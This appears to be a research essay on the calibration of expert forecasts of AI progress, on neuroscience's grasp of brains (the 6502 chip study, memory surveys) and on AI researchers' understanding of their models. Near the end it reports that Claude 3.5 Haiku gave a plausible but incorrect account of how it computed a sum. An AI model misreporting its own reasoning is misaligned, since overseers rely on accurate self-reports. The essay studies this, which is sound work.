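- Will the ability to plan far ahead emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
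- Does a system have to learn by intervening in a complex, real environment, and can deep learning support this?

An optimist might say, for instance, that networks already form abstractions and therefore have great potential, while a pessimist would say that they don't and therefore have little. Whether networks form abstractions is the kind of question researchers can design experiments to answer, which makes it more useful to debate than competing predictions of when AGI will arrive. Planning has since become the easiest ability to test. Models can now carry out software tasks that take human experts hours, although this does not show whether they plan as people do.

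Optimists and pessimists among the interviewees both thought that their own view better reflected how uncertain the study of intelligence is. One of the more optimistic experts complained about people who give HLMI a 0.1% chance of arriving within ten years. Some reasonable theories imply a 50% chance, this expert said, so these people must be more than 99% sure that such theories are wrong.

The arithmetic supports the complaint. If a theory implies a 50% chance, someone whose overall estimate is 0.1% can give that theory a weight of at most 0.2%, since 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001. But a pessimist can use the same argument. If another theory holds that essential insights are missing and implies a chance of only 1%, someone whose overall estimate is 95% can give it a weight of at most about 5%, even if many well-informed people believe it. The argument counts against extreme estimates in either direction,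 but it does not show which theories deserve weight.

Each interviewee claimed to be better than the other side at allowing for error, which is overplacement about humility itself. An optimist and a pessimist cannot each be humbler than the other, so at least some of them were wrong. This overplacement is also hard to correct, because people who are convinced that they are the ones taking uncertainty seriously can read any disagreement as evidence of the other side's overconfidence.

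### Ten gaps scored

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) restates 34 of the limitations as abilities that deep learning had yet to achieve. The table scores ten of these. Some of the evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. AISI published its own list in October 2025. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarises that list, and *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, is the full report.

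| Ability | What it meant | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Building and analysing correct sentences | Chatbots do this routinely | Closed |
| Reading comprehension | Following themes and characters through long texts | Chatbots can discuss long stories, and scores on the QuALITY reading test rose faster than forecasters expected | Closed |
| Mathematical reasoning | Finding proofs and following deductions | AI systems reached the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | Closed |
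| Efficient learning | Learning from small amounts of data | Models pick up a task from a few examples, but only after training on vast amounts of text | Partly closed |
| Navigating brittle environments | Coping with irregular settings where feedback is slow or unclear | Models completed 72.6% of the computer tasks in OSWorld, but AISI reports that one running a vending machine made no profit | Partly closed |
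| Theorising | Proposing theories and testable hypotheses | Models readily propose hypotheses, but most of AISI's experts in 2025 saw a lack of valuable original ones | Partly closed |
| Uncertainty estimation | Representing different types of uncertainty | Models can state probabilities, but AISI notes that they are often confidently wrong | Partly closed |
| Continual learning | Learning continuously as new data comes in | AISI reports that systems arguably have no natural mechanism for doing this on their own | Open |
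| Scalability | Learning new things without disproportionately more data and computing power | Heitmann and colleagues attribute much of the progress to more computing power | Open |
| Causal reasoning | Detecting causal relations in data and generalising from them | Experts have no agreed test | Too vague |

In 2023 a commenter on an internet forum claimed that AI had already broken through most of the barriers in Cremer's study, and gave grammar as an example. For these ten items, the claim was premature. The gaps in grammar and reading comprehension had probably closed by then, but the best score on the MATH test that year was 69.6%, and AI did not reach Olympiad gold until two years later. By the end of 2025, only three of the ten gaps had closed. The ten were chosen because some evidence exists for them or because their vagueness is instructive, so the proportion closed across the whole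 list may differ. The full list also includes conscious perception, which is even harder to score than causal reasoning.

AI's grammar may have been better than the experts thought. In 2019 MIT News contrasted the "narrow, statistical" grasp of language in AI models with people's creative way of speaking, and reported that researchers had begun training models on grammatical rules, which seemed to help. But OpenAI's GPT-2 was already writing mostly grammatical paragraphs that year, and later models became fluent by predicting more text, without anyone teaching them the rules. The experts who listed grammar as missing were therefore either describing older systems or asking for more than correct sentences.

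Deep learning's poor scalability was a real limitation and probably still is, but it did not stop progress over the past six years. The pessimists were right that it would need far more data and computing power to learn more, but they underestimated how much companies would spend on both. This limitation may still become an obstacle in the next six years if money, chips or data run short.

The gaps that closed are also the ones with good tests. A computer can often check the answer to a mathematics problem, which gives researchers a score to compare and a reliable signal for training. Nobody has anything similar for common sense or causal reasoning, so progress in grammar and mathematics does not show that the vaguer gaps will close equally fast. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* argues more broadly that deep learning researchers have proved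 sceptics wrong before but that the past does not predict the future. That goes too far, because the record should at least make people wary of calling a gap permanent when researchers can measure it and train models to close it.

Some gaps matter more because closing them would help to close others. In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone mapped which abilities might depend on others and picked out two as possible early warnings of rapid progress. One was the ability to break down what a system perceives into abstract, reusable parts, similar to symbols. They thought grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation depended on it. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store, retrieve and update knowledge, which they thought would help systems to learn continually and cope with brittle environments.

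They drew the map themselves, without a panel of experts, and called the results preliminary. Later developments fit the part about memory fairly well. Models still have trouble retaining what they learn while in use, and the gaps in the two abilities that supposedly depend on memory remain open or only partly closed. The part about symbols is harder to judge. Models became much better at grammar and mathematics although nobody built symbol-like representations into them. The networks may have formed such representations during training, but researchers would have to look inside the models to find out.

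### Passing a test without having the ability

A sceptic can accept all the test results and still deny that a gap has closed, because a system may pass a test without having the ability the expert meant. Marcus made this argument about a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. In one game, Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The program learned to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, and a popular video claimed that it "realizes" this is the best method.

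Marcus replied that the program had no concept of a tunnel or a wall. He cited researchers at the company Vicarious, who found that a more efficient successor to the program failed after small changes to the game, such as moving the paddle up or down or inserting an extra wall. Crediting the program with such concepts is the mistake that psychologists who study animals call overattribution, which means crediting an animal with a richer understanding than its behaviour shows.

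This argument worked because it led to a prediction that others could test. If a system has only learned a shortcut, it should fail when someone changes details that would not trouble a person who understood the task. Jia and Liang added their irrelevant sentences to test for this. The Mathematical Olympiad's organisers set new problems each year, which gives some protection against systems that have simply memorised the answers. Anyone who suspects that a chatbot has read about schmisters can test it with another invented word.

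The argument becomes much weaker if the system passes every variation its critics can devise. Someone who still says the system lacks "real" understanding is no longer naming anything it cannot do. That may be a reasonable position about consciousness or the nature of meaning, but it cannot help predict what the next system will fail at.

Another version of the objection concerns how a system acquires an ability. The India Forum (2026) argues that language models skip a problem children have to solve when learning language. A child hears speech as a continuous stream of sound, or sees sign language as a continuous stream of movement, with nothing marking where one word ends and the next begins. The child has to find the words and then work out how they combine into phrases within phrases. A language model receives text that programmers have already divided into tokens, which are words or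 parts of words.

The comparison is a good reason not to treat a fluent chatbot as an explanation of how children learn. But it does not reopen the grammar gap, which Cremer and Whittlestone describe as an inability to construct and decompose sentences correctly. Which gap matters depends on the purpose. A translator worried about her job needs to know how well the machine writes, while a psychologist needs to know how it learned. One reason the gap in efficient learning is only partly closed is that a model that can learn a new word from one definition has first seen vastly more language than any child.

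When experts do not say in advance what would count as closing a gap, pessimists and optimists can both adjust their claims later. Pessimists can say they meant something deeper than the test measured, and optimists can call a gap closed as soon as one score rises. Cremer suggested that pessimists should set tasks that would make them more optimistic if a system succeeded, and that optimists should then try to solve those tasks with deep learning. This would make pessimists commit themselves before seeing the result and prevent optimists from choosing an easier test.

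### The gaps AISI named in 2025

AISI's list comes closer to meeting this standard because it pairs each of its eight limitations with evidence that would indicate progress. Heitmann and colleagues based the list on published research, expert interviews and a workshop at the institute. They asked what AI would still need to automate most cognitive labour, which is what AISI means by AGI. AISI's summary discusses six limitations, and a year later one can begin to check them.

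**Long tasks.** In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could soon automate most mental tasks that take a person less than a second. AISI reported that by late 2025 people still had an advantage in tasks that took more than a few hours. It cited METR's finding that the length of software tasks models could complete was doubling about every seven months. If that continued, models would succeed at month-long tasks half the time by 2030.

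Progress since then has been faster than this. The Mythos preview of May 2026 had a time horizon of 186 minutes at 80% success. A working month is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, so reaching it would take just under six doublings. At seven months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon around autumn 2029, with 80% success rather than 50%. The gap is partly closed, at least for software. AISI had noted the need to find out how well the trend applies to other kinds of work.

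**Reliability.** AISI points out that small errors can add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy per step, this rises to 90%.

The same arithmetic shows how far an 80% success rate is from what many jobs require. Suppose a model's failures occur at a constant rate, so that its chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task. A time horizon of 186 minutes at 80% success then shrinks at 99% success to

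186 × ln(0.99) / ln(0.80) ≈ 8 minutes

This is only a rough guide, because models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. But it shows how a model could perform impressively on long tasks and still be unsuitable for work where one failure in five would be a disaster. This gap is also only partly closed.

**Work that is hard to verify.** AISI found that models matched human experts in some areas of mathematics and programming, where researchers can easily check an answer and reward the model for it. The models lagged in work that depends on taste, or on decisions whose results take years to appear. AISI suggested that winning an essay prize would be a sign of progress. Hard-to-verify tasks were still one of Amodei's reservations in February 2026. Models can do such work, so the gap is partly closed, but judging how well they do it also depends on taste.

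**Messy environments.** This gap is at best partly closed. In an experiment by Anthropic, its model Claude ran the vending machine business listed in the table. In another project, AI Village, teams of AI agents tried tasks such as raising money for charity. Both projects revealed surprising weaknesses. METR's second trial with programmers, which was inconclusive, took place in real software projects, which are equally messy. But it measured people working with AI, so it provides little evidence of what the AI could have done alone.

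**Adaptability.** New employees learn on the job, and some of AISI's experts thought AGI would be impossible without a similar ability. Cremer's interviewees had called it continual learning more than five years earlier. A model can keep notes and reread them, which requires only that it can process enough text at once, or it can change its own internal connections in response to experience. A model that rereads its notes may behave as if it had learned, although its network hasn't changed. People who care only about results might therefore consider the gap partly closed, but those who want the network itself to learn would not.

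Most of AISI's experts regarded AI's lack of **original insight** as a major shortcoming. AI agents that wrote scientific papers had generally recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. Signs of progress would include AI-written papers in leading journals and a higher share of AI-generated hypotheses that turn out to be right. This judgement dates from September 2025 and will probably become outdated first in mathematics, where computers can check new proofs and companies can train models to find them. It may hold longer in fields that need slow experiments.

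AISI mostly interviewed people who think scaling up language models will be enough to reach AGI, because it wanted to study near-term barriers. Experts who think a new approach is needed might have named deeper gaps, as some of Cremer's interviewees did. A shorter list may therefore reflect the choice of experts as well as progress since 2020.

Two of AISI's concerns have no clear counterpart among the 34 abilities from Cremer's interviews: that systems fail to stay on course for hours or days, and that they invent facts and present them confidently. Several of the 34 abilities would help with the first problem, and better uncertainty estimation might reduce the second. Few people would have noticed either problem in 2019, because systems could not yet attempt long tasks or answer questions on almost any subject. Some gaps become visible only after others have closed, so it is hard to estimate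 how many a current list omits.

Such a list also depends on the goal. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what would enable or block AGI by 2040. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of that person's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly 20%, so a typical expert thinks something will probably prevent AGI until 2040.

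Under the panel's definition, a system could overcome every limitation that Cremer and AISI recorded and still not be AGI, because it cost ten times as much as the workers it could replace. Cremer deliberately left cost out of her definition of HLMI, and AISI was concerned with technical ability.

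## What scientists claim to understand about brains and minds

Many of the abilities that experts say AI lacks, such as flexible memory and causal reasoning, are modeled on the human mind, so anyone who says machines lack them is relying partly on what scientists have learned about people. It is hard to judge how well those scientists understand the brain, because nobody has a correct description of it, like the one engineers have of a computer chip, to compare with their accounts.

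### Neuroscience on a computer chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and Atari games consoles. Engineers had already photographed the chip, mapped its wiring and written a program that simulates it exactly. Jonas and Kording could therefore record all 3,510 of its transistors (tiny switches) while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the games as an animal's behaviour and the transistors' switching as the firing of neurons.

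Electrical engineering students learn that a microprocessor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Circuits called adders do the arithmetic. They are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead towards this account.

| Method | What it returned | What it missed |
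|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type, and the sorting did not reveal how it computes |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one of the games needed | These transistors perform simple functions, such as addition, that have nothing to do with a particular game |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that responded strongly to brightness | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting the brightness |
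| Averaging activity over a region of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products that said little about the flow of information |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
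| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

The experiment with disabled transistors shows that researchers can predict the effects of damage without understanding the system. Nearly half the transistors made no difference when Jonas and Kording disabled them, and 1,560 were necessary for all three games. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that the other 186 included "Donkey Kong transistors". She could correctly predict that Donkey Kong would fail without them. But if they served only that game, every other game should run without them, even games she had not tried, and Jonas and Kording think this unlikely. Predicting the effect of damage is therefore good evidence of understanding only if the prediction also holds in new situations.

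Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is very different from a brain, but they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types, have far more inputs than transistors do, and evolved rather than being designed by a small team. The chip has one type of component and behaves the same way every time, and researchers can observe or disable any part of it.

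This reply answers the idea that neuroscientists only need more data well, since Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want. It is weaker for methods that rely on features brains have and chips lack. Parts of the brain are more specialised than parts of a general-purpose chip, so a neuron's activity may reveal more about its function than a transistor's does. Jonas and Kording accept that this is arguable, but warn that neurons within a single brain area also respond in very different ways. They also concede that their experiment would have revealed more if they had made the chip repeat one operation instead of starting a whole game. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one mental operation, though Jonas and Kording consider this extremely difficult.

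The study also tested methods rather than people. Jonas and Kording knew how the chip worked, and they did not ask other neuroscientists to interpret the results and state their confidence, so the study doesn't show that neuroscientists would have claimed too much. It does show that a system can have tuned responses and brain-like rhythms that reveal little about how it works, so finding them in a brain is not enough to show that anyone understands the brain. Even Jonas and Kording, who knew the chip, could not predict all the results, because they had expected its rhythms to have much sharper peaks.

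### A promised brain and an estimated one

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference in Oxford that scientists could build an artificial human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project under his leadership, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists said in an open letter that the project's narrow approach had created a significant risk of failure. Markram lost control of the project in 2015, and the project shifted towards building tools for other researchers.

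The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced detailed maps of some 200 brain regions, a shared computing platform and brain-inspired computers, but it had not simulated a human brain. The best-known simulation from Markram's laboratory, published in 2015, covered about 31,000 neurons in a piece of rat brain. A human brain has about 86 billion, nearly three million times as many.

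Markram's deadline passed in 2019 without anything close to a simulated human brain. He gave no probability, so we cannot measure his calibration from this claim, and the project's goals later changed, which makes its outcome a poor test of his original plan. Critics had identified some of the obstacles early on, including the lack of data about individual neurons and their connections. The simulation of the 6502 worked because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, but neuroscientists do not know how each neuron in a human brain responds to its inputs.

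A more cautious approach is to estimate how much computing power would match the human brain, without promising to build a brain. Carlsmith (2020) made such estimates for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, after consulting more than 30 experts. His estimates are in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs per second, and they assume that someone would find the right software.

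Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. He estimated what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail, and scaled up from parts whose work computers can imitate, such as the retina. He also looked for upper limits in the brain's energy use and considered how much information its parts can exchange. The first method alone gave a range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a factor of ten thousand. He concluded that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ below 10%.

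That difference greatly affects forecasts. If the computing power that a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years, it would take about 20 doublings, or 50 years, to grow by a factor of a million. Quoting only Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ would therefore hide decades of uncertainty.

Carlsmith's range is wide but could still be wrong, and nobody can check it yet. If a system running on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s matched people at every task, that would show that this much computing power is enough. But if systems with that much power kept falling short, their software could be at fault, so their failure would not prove the estimate too low. Carlsmith gave an estimate despite the uncertainty, and he did not treat his best guess as established.

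### How brains store memories

The brain's computing power is hard to estimate partly because researchers must decide which biological details matter, and research on memory faces the same difficulty. Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. In *What is memory?*, Poo and colleagues (2016) described the mechanism of memory as one of biology's great unsolved problems, but also wrote that there was "a clear consensus on where the memory engram is stored". They placed it in particular groups of synapses, the connections between neurons.

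These two statements are compatible, because a person can know where something is without knowing how it works. But the claim of consensus was disputable. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) reported in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* that most studies supported a role for synapses but conclusive evidence was still lacking.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, tested the supposed consensus on how the brain stores long-term memories by surveying 312 neuroscientists in 2024. A clear majority (70.5%) agreed that these memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of synapses, rather than in finer molecular details, but many did not. Some who agreed added comments such as "wild speculation", which the percentage does not reflect.

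Respondents agreed less about the details. Most thought that reading a memory would require measuring structures about 500 nanometres across (half a thousandth of a millimetre), and that the arrangement of atoms within molecules would not matter. They disagreed about which features between those scales were critical. Memory researchers have no agreed equivalent of the genetic code, in which groups of three DNA letters specify the building blocks of proteins.

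Only 45.6% of respondents agreed that, with enough scientific knowledge, one could read at least one specific memory from a complete static map of a brain, including its molecules. Such a map would show the connections and synapses that 70.5% had named as the main basis of memory. About a quarter of respondents must therefore have accepted this basis for memory without agreeing that a memory could be read from the map. These views don't necessarily conflict, since those respondents may have thought that interpreting the map would also require recordings of the brain in action, as 46.5% of all respondents did.

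The survey's respondents then estimated how likely it was that a brain preserved under ideal conditions with chemicals and cold would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median answer was 41%, but answers peaked near 10% and 75%, so many respondents were much surer than the median suggests.

People who gave higher estimates also tended to guess that others would give higher ones, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (1 would mean that the estimates and guesses followed exactly the same order). Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues take this as a sign that respondents may not appreciate how widely opinions vary. That is plausible, but the correlation does not show how far off the guesses were. It can also be reasonable to use one's own opinion as evidence of what similarly trained people think.

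Engram specialists did not clearly differ from other neuroscientists. The median estimate was 30% among people who had published on engrams and 50% among people from a broader neuroscience conference, but chance could explain the gap. Only 33 specialists responded, and 25 finished, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. The response rates were 12.1% for the specialists and 7.3% for the others. Respondents did not know the specific questions in advance, so they are less likely to have taken part because of strong views on preserved brains.

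The respondents were far more cautious than Markram in forecasting whole-brain simulations. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of a faithful simulation of the roundworm *C. elegans* by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. For a human, the median answer was 2075 for a 10% chance and 2200 for a 90% chance, which was the latest year the survey offered apart from "Never".

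### Forecasts of experience in machines

Decoding a memory from a preserved brain would settle at least part of the argument about memory. Researchers have no comparable agreed test for whether an AI system has subjective experience. They disagree about what would count as evidence and what that evidence would show.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as a first-person view of the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part. They had published machine-learning papers but were not specialists in consciousness.

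In one survey, some researchers estimated how likely AI with subjective experience was to exist by given dates. Their median estimates were 1% that it existed already, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Others estimated when the chance would reach given levels, and their median answers were 2030 for 10%, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. The estimate for 2100 was therefore 70% or 90%, depending on how the question was asked.

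Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers so that they could compare the two groups at the same dates. The median chances for 2050 were almost identical, at 49% and 50%, but for 2034 they were 30% among researchers asked by date and 12% among those asked by probability. In surveys about HLMI, the form of the question had changed the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving. In this survey, it hardly affected that date, but it changed how sure researchers seemed about when such AI would arrive.

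The version that asked for dates was also flawed because respondents could not answer "never". In a separate question, the researchers gave a median chance of 10%, and an average of 29%, that AI would never have subjective experience. Anyone who puts that chance above 10% cannot consistently name a year by which AI is 90% likely to have subjective experience, so this version had no way to record what they believed.

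Respondents also did not all use the same concepts. Philosophers often equate consciousness with subjective experience, but only 53% of the AI researchers asked said that consciousness required it. They had seen only a short definition at that point, so some may have misunderstood the term. In another question, 254 researchers gave a median chance of 40% that AI capable of pain and suffering would exist by 2100. This is consistent with the 70% for subjective experience, since a system might have visual experiences without being able to suffer. Dreksler and colleagues think that drawing attention to suffering also made respondents more sceptical, even though their definition of subjective experience already mentioned pain.

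The American public gave forecasts much like the researchers', including the same median date of 2050 for a 50% chance. Technical knowledge of AI may therefore not help much in answering this question. Both groups also gave a median chance of 60% that, if an AI system had subjective experience, people would be able to tell. That is fairly optimistic given that researchers do not agree on a test, although respondents may expect someone to develop one.

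### Guesses about colleagues

Without a test, nobody can tell from these forecasts whether the researchers are calibrated. An estimate of 1% for present systems might be too high or far too low. Surveys can reveal inconsistent answers and differences in how people interpret a question. They can also check whether experts know what their colleagues think, by comparing experts' guesses with their colleagues' responses.

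In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people about "digital minds", meaning computer systems with subjective experience and a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's. Participants estimated the chance that digital minds would exist by 2040, then guessed the median answer in their own field. Accurate guesses could increase their pay.

| Group | Participants | Average guess of group's median | Actual median |
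|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| People with no specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

AI research and policy experts guessed 18 points too low, an error unlikely to be due to chance. An expert in this group who answered 50% may have thought her answer was unusually high when it was typical. The philosophers and other academics seem to have known their colleagues' views better, but this could be luck. Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 34% on average, although the actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%, so a group whose median happened to be about a third would look well informed.

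These groups are small and do not represent their professions. Caviola and Saad warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important were probably overrepresented. An AI expert might know what most AI experts think and still guess wrongly because she does not know who took the survey.

In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers made the opposite error. When 269 of them guessed their group's median probability for 2034, the median guess was 50%, twice the actual figure of 25%. But when others were asked for the year at which their group gave even odds, the median guess was 2050, which was correct. How well researchers seemed to know their colleagues' opinions depended partly on how the question was asked.

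Researchers can also know what their colleagues think without knowing whether those colleagues are right. Caviola and Saad tested whether participants' accuracy in guessing their peers' views was related to their answers to about 50 other questions. More accurate participants tended to expect faster growth in the number of digital minds, but none of the relationships was statistically significant after correcting for the number tested.

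## What AI researchers claim to understand about the models they build

AI researchers can read every number inside a network they have built, much as Jonas and Kording could record every transistor in their chip. But unlike the chip's circuits, which engineers designed, a language model's circuits form during training, while a program adjusts billions of numbers to make the model's predictions more accurate. The people who built a model may therefore know exactly how they trained it but very little about how it works.

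### Three kinds of understanding

A researcher who claims to understand a model may be able to predict how well it will perform overall, to predict what it will do in a particular situation, or to explain how it arrives at an answer. When OpenAI trained GPT-4, its researchers could do only the first of these well. According to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they began with much smaller models and measured the loss of each one, meaning how badly it predicted the next word of text it had not seen. They then fitted a curve:

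loss = a × C^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, and c is the loss that would remain if that power were unlimited. Because b is negative, loss falls as C grows. Each of the smaller models was trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately.

The curve did not show which abilities the model would have. In one test, a model must judge whether someone made a sensible bet, ignoring whether the bet paid off. Several earlier models had done worse on this test as they grew larger, but GPT-4 got almost every question right. OpenAI gave this as an example of an ability that is still hard to predict. The score also does not explain how GPT-4 judges a bet.

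Researchers can also predict behaviour without being able to explain it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates how often the company's new model, Sol, would break its content rules. OpenAI took real conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last reply, and counted the violations. It estimated that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break the rule on harassment. When OpenAI tested the procedure on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it knew, the median error was a factor of 1.2, so for half the categories a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be estimated at between about 8 and 12.

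The method can only find behaviour that ordinary chats provoke. OpenAI also could not check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the procedure. It therefore missed the kind of feedback that may explain why weather forecasters are so well calibrated.

### Predicting experiments

Researchers predict results whenever they decide which idea is worth trying. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they do this. The study asked 25 specialists in language models to compare 45 pairs of ideas, such as two ways of improving a model's reasoning. Five specialists read descriptions of each pair and judged which idea had worked better in published experiments. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance.

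Counting only the best specialist on each of the five topics raises the figure to 60%, but Wen and colleagues chose these people by their scores on the same pairs. With only 45 pairs, the majority's long-run accuracy could be from about 35% to 63%, so the specialists may have had some skill.

They did not have much of a shared view either. On average a specialist agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which sounds high, and Wen and colleagues compare it with agreement among reviewers at a leading conference. But each person's own vote counts towards the majority. If five people toss coins, there are 32 equally likely results, of which 2 are unanimous, 10 split four to one and 20 split three to two. The average agreement is

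(2 × 5 + 10 × 4 + 20 × 3) / (32 × 5) ≈ 69%

The specialists were only six points above that.

This doesn't show that they were overconfident, because nobody asked how sure they were. They also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and the ideas were other people's. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a follow-up, assumes that researchers routinely form useful intuitions about which idea will do better. The 45 pairs don't support this assumption, though it may be true of researchers' own projects.

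The results were at least partly predictable. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right about half the time at first, but after training on 6,000 earlier pairs it was right on 77% of 1,585 new ones, which luck cannot explain. On the specialists' 45 pairs, which seem to have been harder, a system built around the model got 29 right, seven more than the specialists' majority, though that lead could be luck. Published papers apparently contain much information about what works that the specialists had not absorbed. Wen and colleagues tested the system for shortcuts, such as preferring the longer description, and found little sign of them, but they cannot rule out that it relies on accidental clues in how papers are written.

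Few researchers record how confident they are before an experiment. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports 213 forecasts, with odds, that one team made about experiments on a neural network. Of these, 110 came true, 75 did not, and the team could not score the other 28. Although 59% of the scored forecasts came true, this doesn't show whether the team's odds were well calibrated, because the team counted a forecast that didn't come true as a miss even if they had given it a low chance.

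Two of the forecasts illustrate the difference between predicting performance and explaining it. The team gave a 65% chance that its network would beat a rival's average score of 96.64 over 30 tasks, and the network scored 96.71. The team also suspected that one part of the network was hurting performance on two of the tasks, and forecast that switching this part off would recover at least half of the loss on both. Doing so raised the score on one task by 2.66 points, more than the forecast required, but did not change the score on the other. The team had already doubted this explanation, giving the forecast a 40% chance at first and only 25% on rereading it before the run.

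Even a perfect forecaster would get some results wrong, because the same experiment can turn out differently when repeated. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, and measured the errors relative to how much scores usually changed between experiments. Always predicting that the next score would equal the last gave an average error of 0.608. To see how much of this was noise, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random starting points. Someone who knew the true average result of every experiment would still have had an error of at least 0.211, about a third of the 0.608.

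Human experts seem to handle this noise better than the models. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 experts and a series of AI models design experiments to solve research problems. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' level with less than half the computing time. But in the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the most successful experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Another strong model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. At least some experts therefore had a practical way to recognize what they did not know.

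### Explanations that failed later checks

Interpretability researchers try to explain how networks produce their answers. Their explanations often look convincing, but some have failed when other researchers tested them. One popular technique highlights the parts of a photograph that supposedly led a network to recognise, say, a bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the numbers in trained networks with random ones, so that the networks could no longer recognise anything. Some versions of the technique still produced almost the same highlighted pictures. The pictures looked sensible because they showed the bird's outline, but they could not have explained what the network had learned.

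Research on language models led to a similar disappointment. Researchers often interpret an artificial neuron by finding the sentences that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) did this for the same neurons with several collections of text. A neuron that seemed to represent one simple idea in one collection could seem to represent a quite different idea in another.

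Even experiments that interfere with a network can mislead. Researchers had developed a way to find the layers of a language model that seemed to store a particular fact, such as the city in which a landmark stands. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that they could often change the fact just as well by editing other layers, and that its apparent location was almost no help in choosing where to edit. The original experiments may have been right about which layers mattered for recalling the fact, but they did not support the natural conclusion that the fact was stored there like a file in a folder.

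Researchers' feeling that they understand a model is poor evidence that they do, as it is for people who feel they understand zips and flush toilets. But interpretability researchers check each other's explanations, and they found all three of these failures that way.

Their more recent claims are narrower. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another determined that it must end in 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it gave the plausible but incorrect explanation that it had carried the one, as schools teach. Lindsey and colleagues tested their account by suppressing parts of the network and checking whether the answers changed as expected. They reported that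 their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered its ambitions in the same year. It had put much of its effort into a technique that splits a network's activity into thousands of features, many of which people can recognise. When the team used these features to detect harmful requests, they performed worse than a much simpler method. The team reported the failure, moved most of its effort to other work, and later said it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely.

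### What the field knows and its members have not learned

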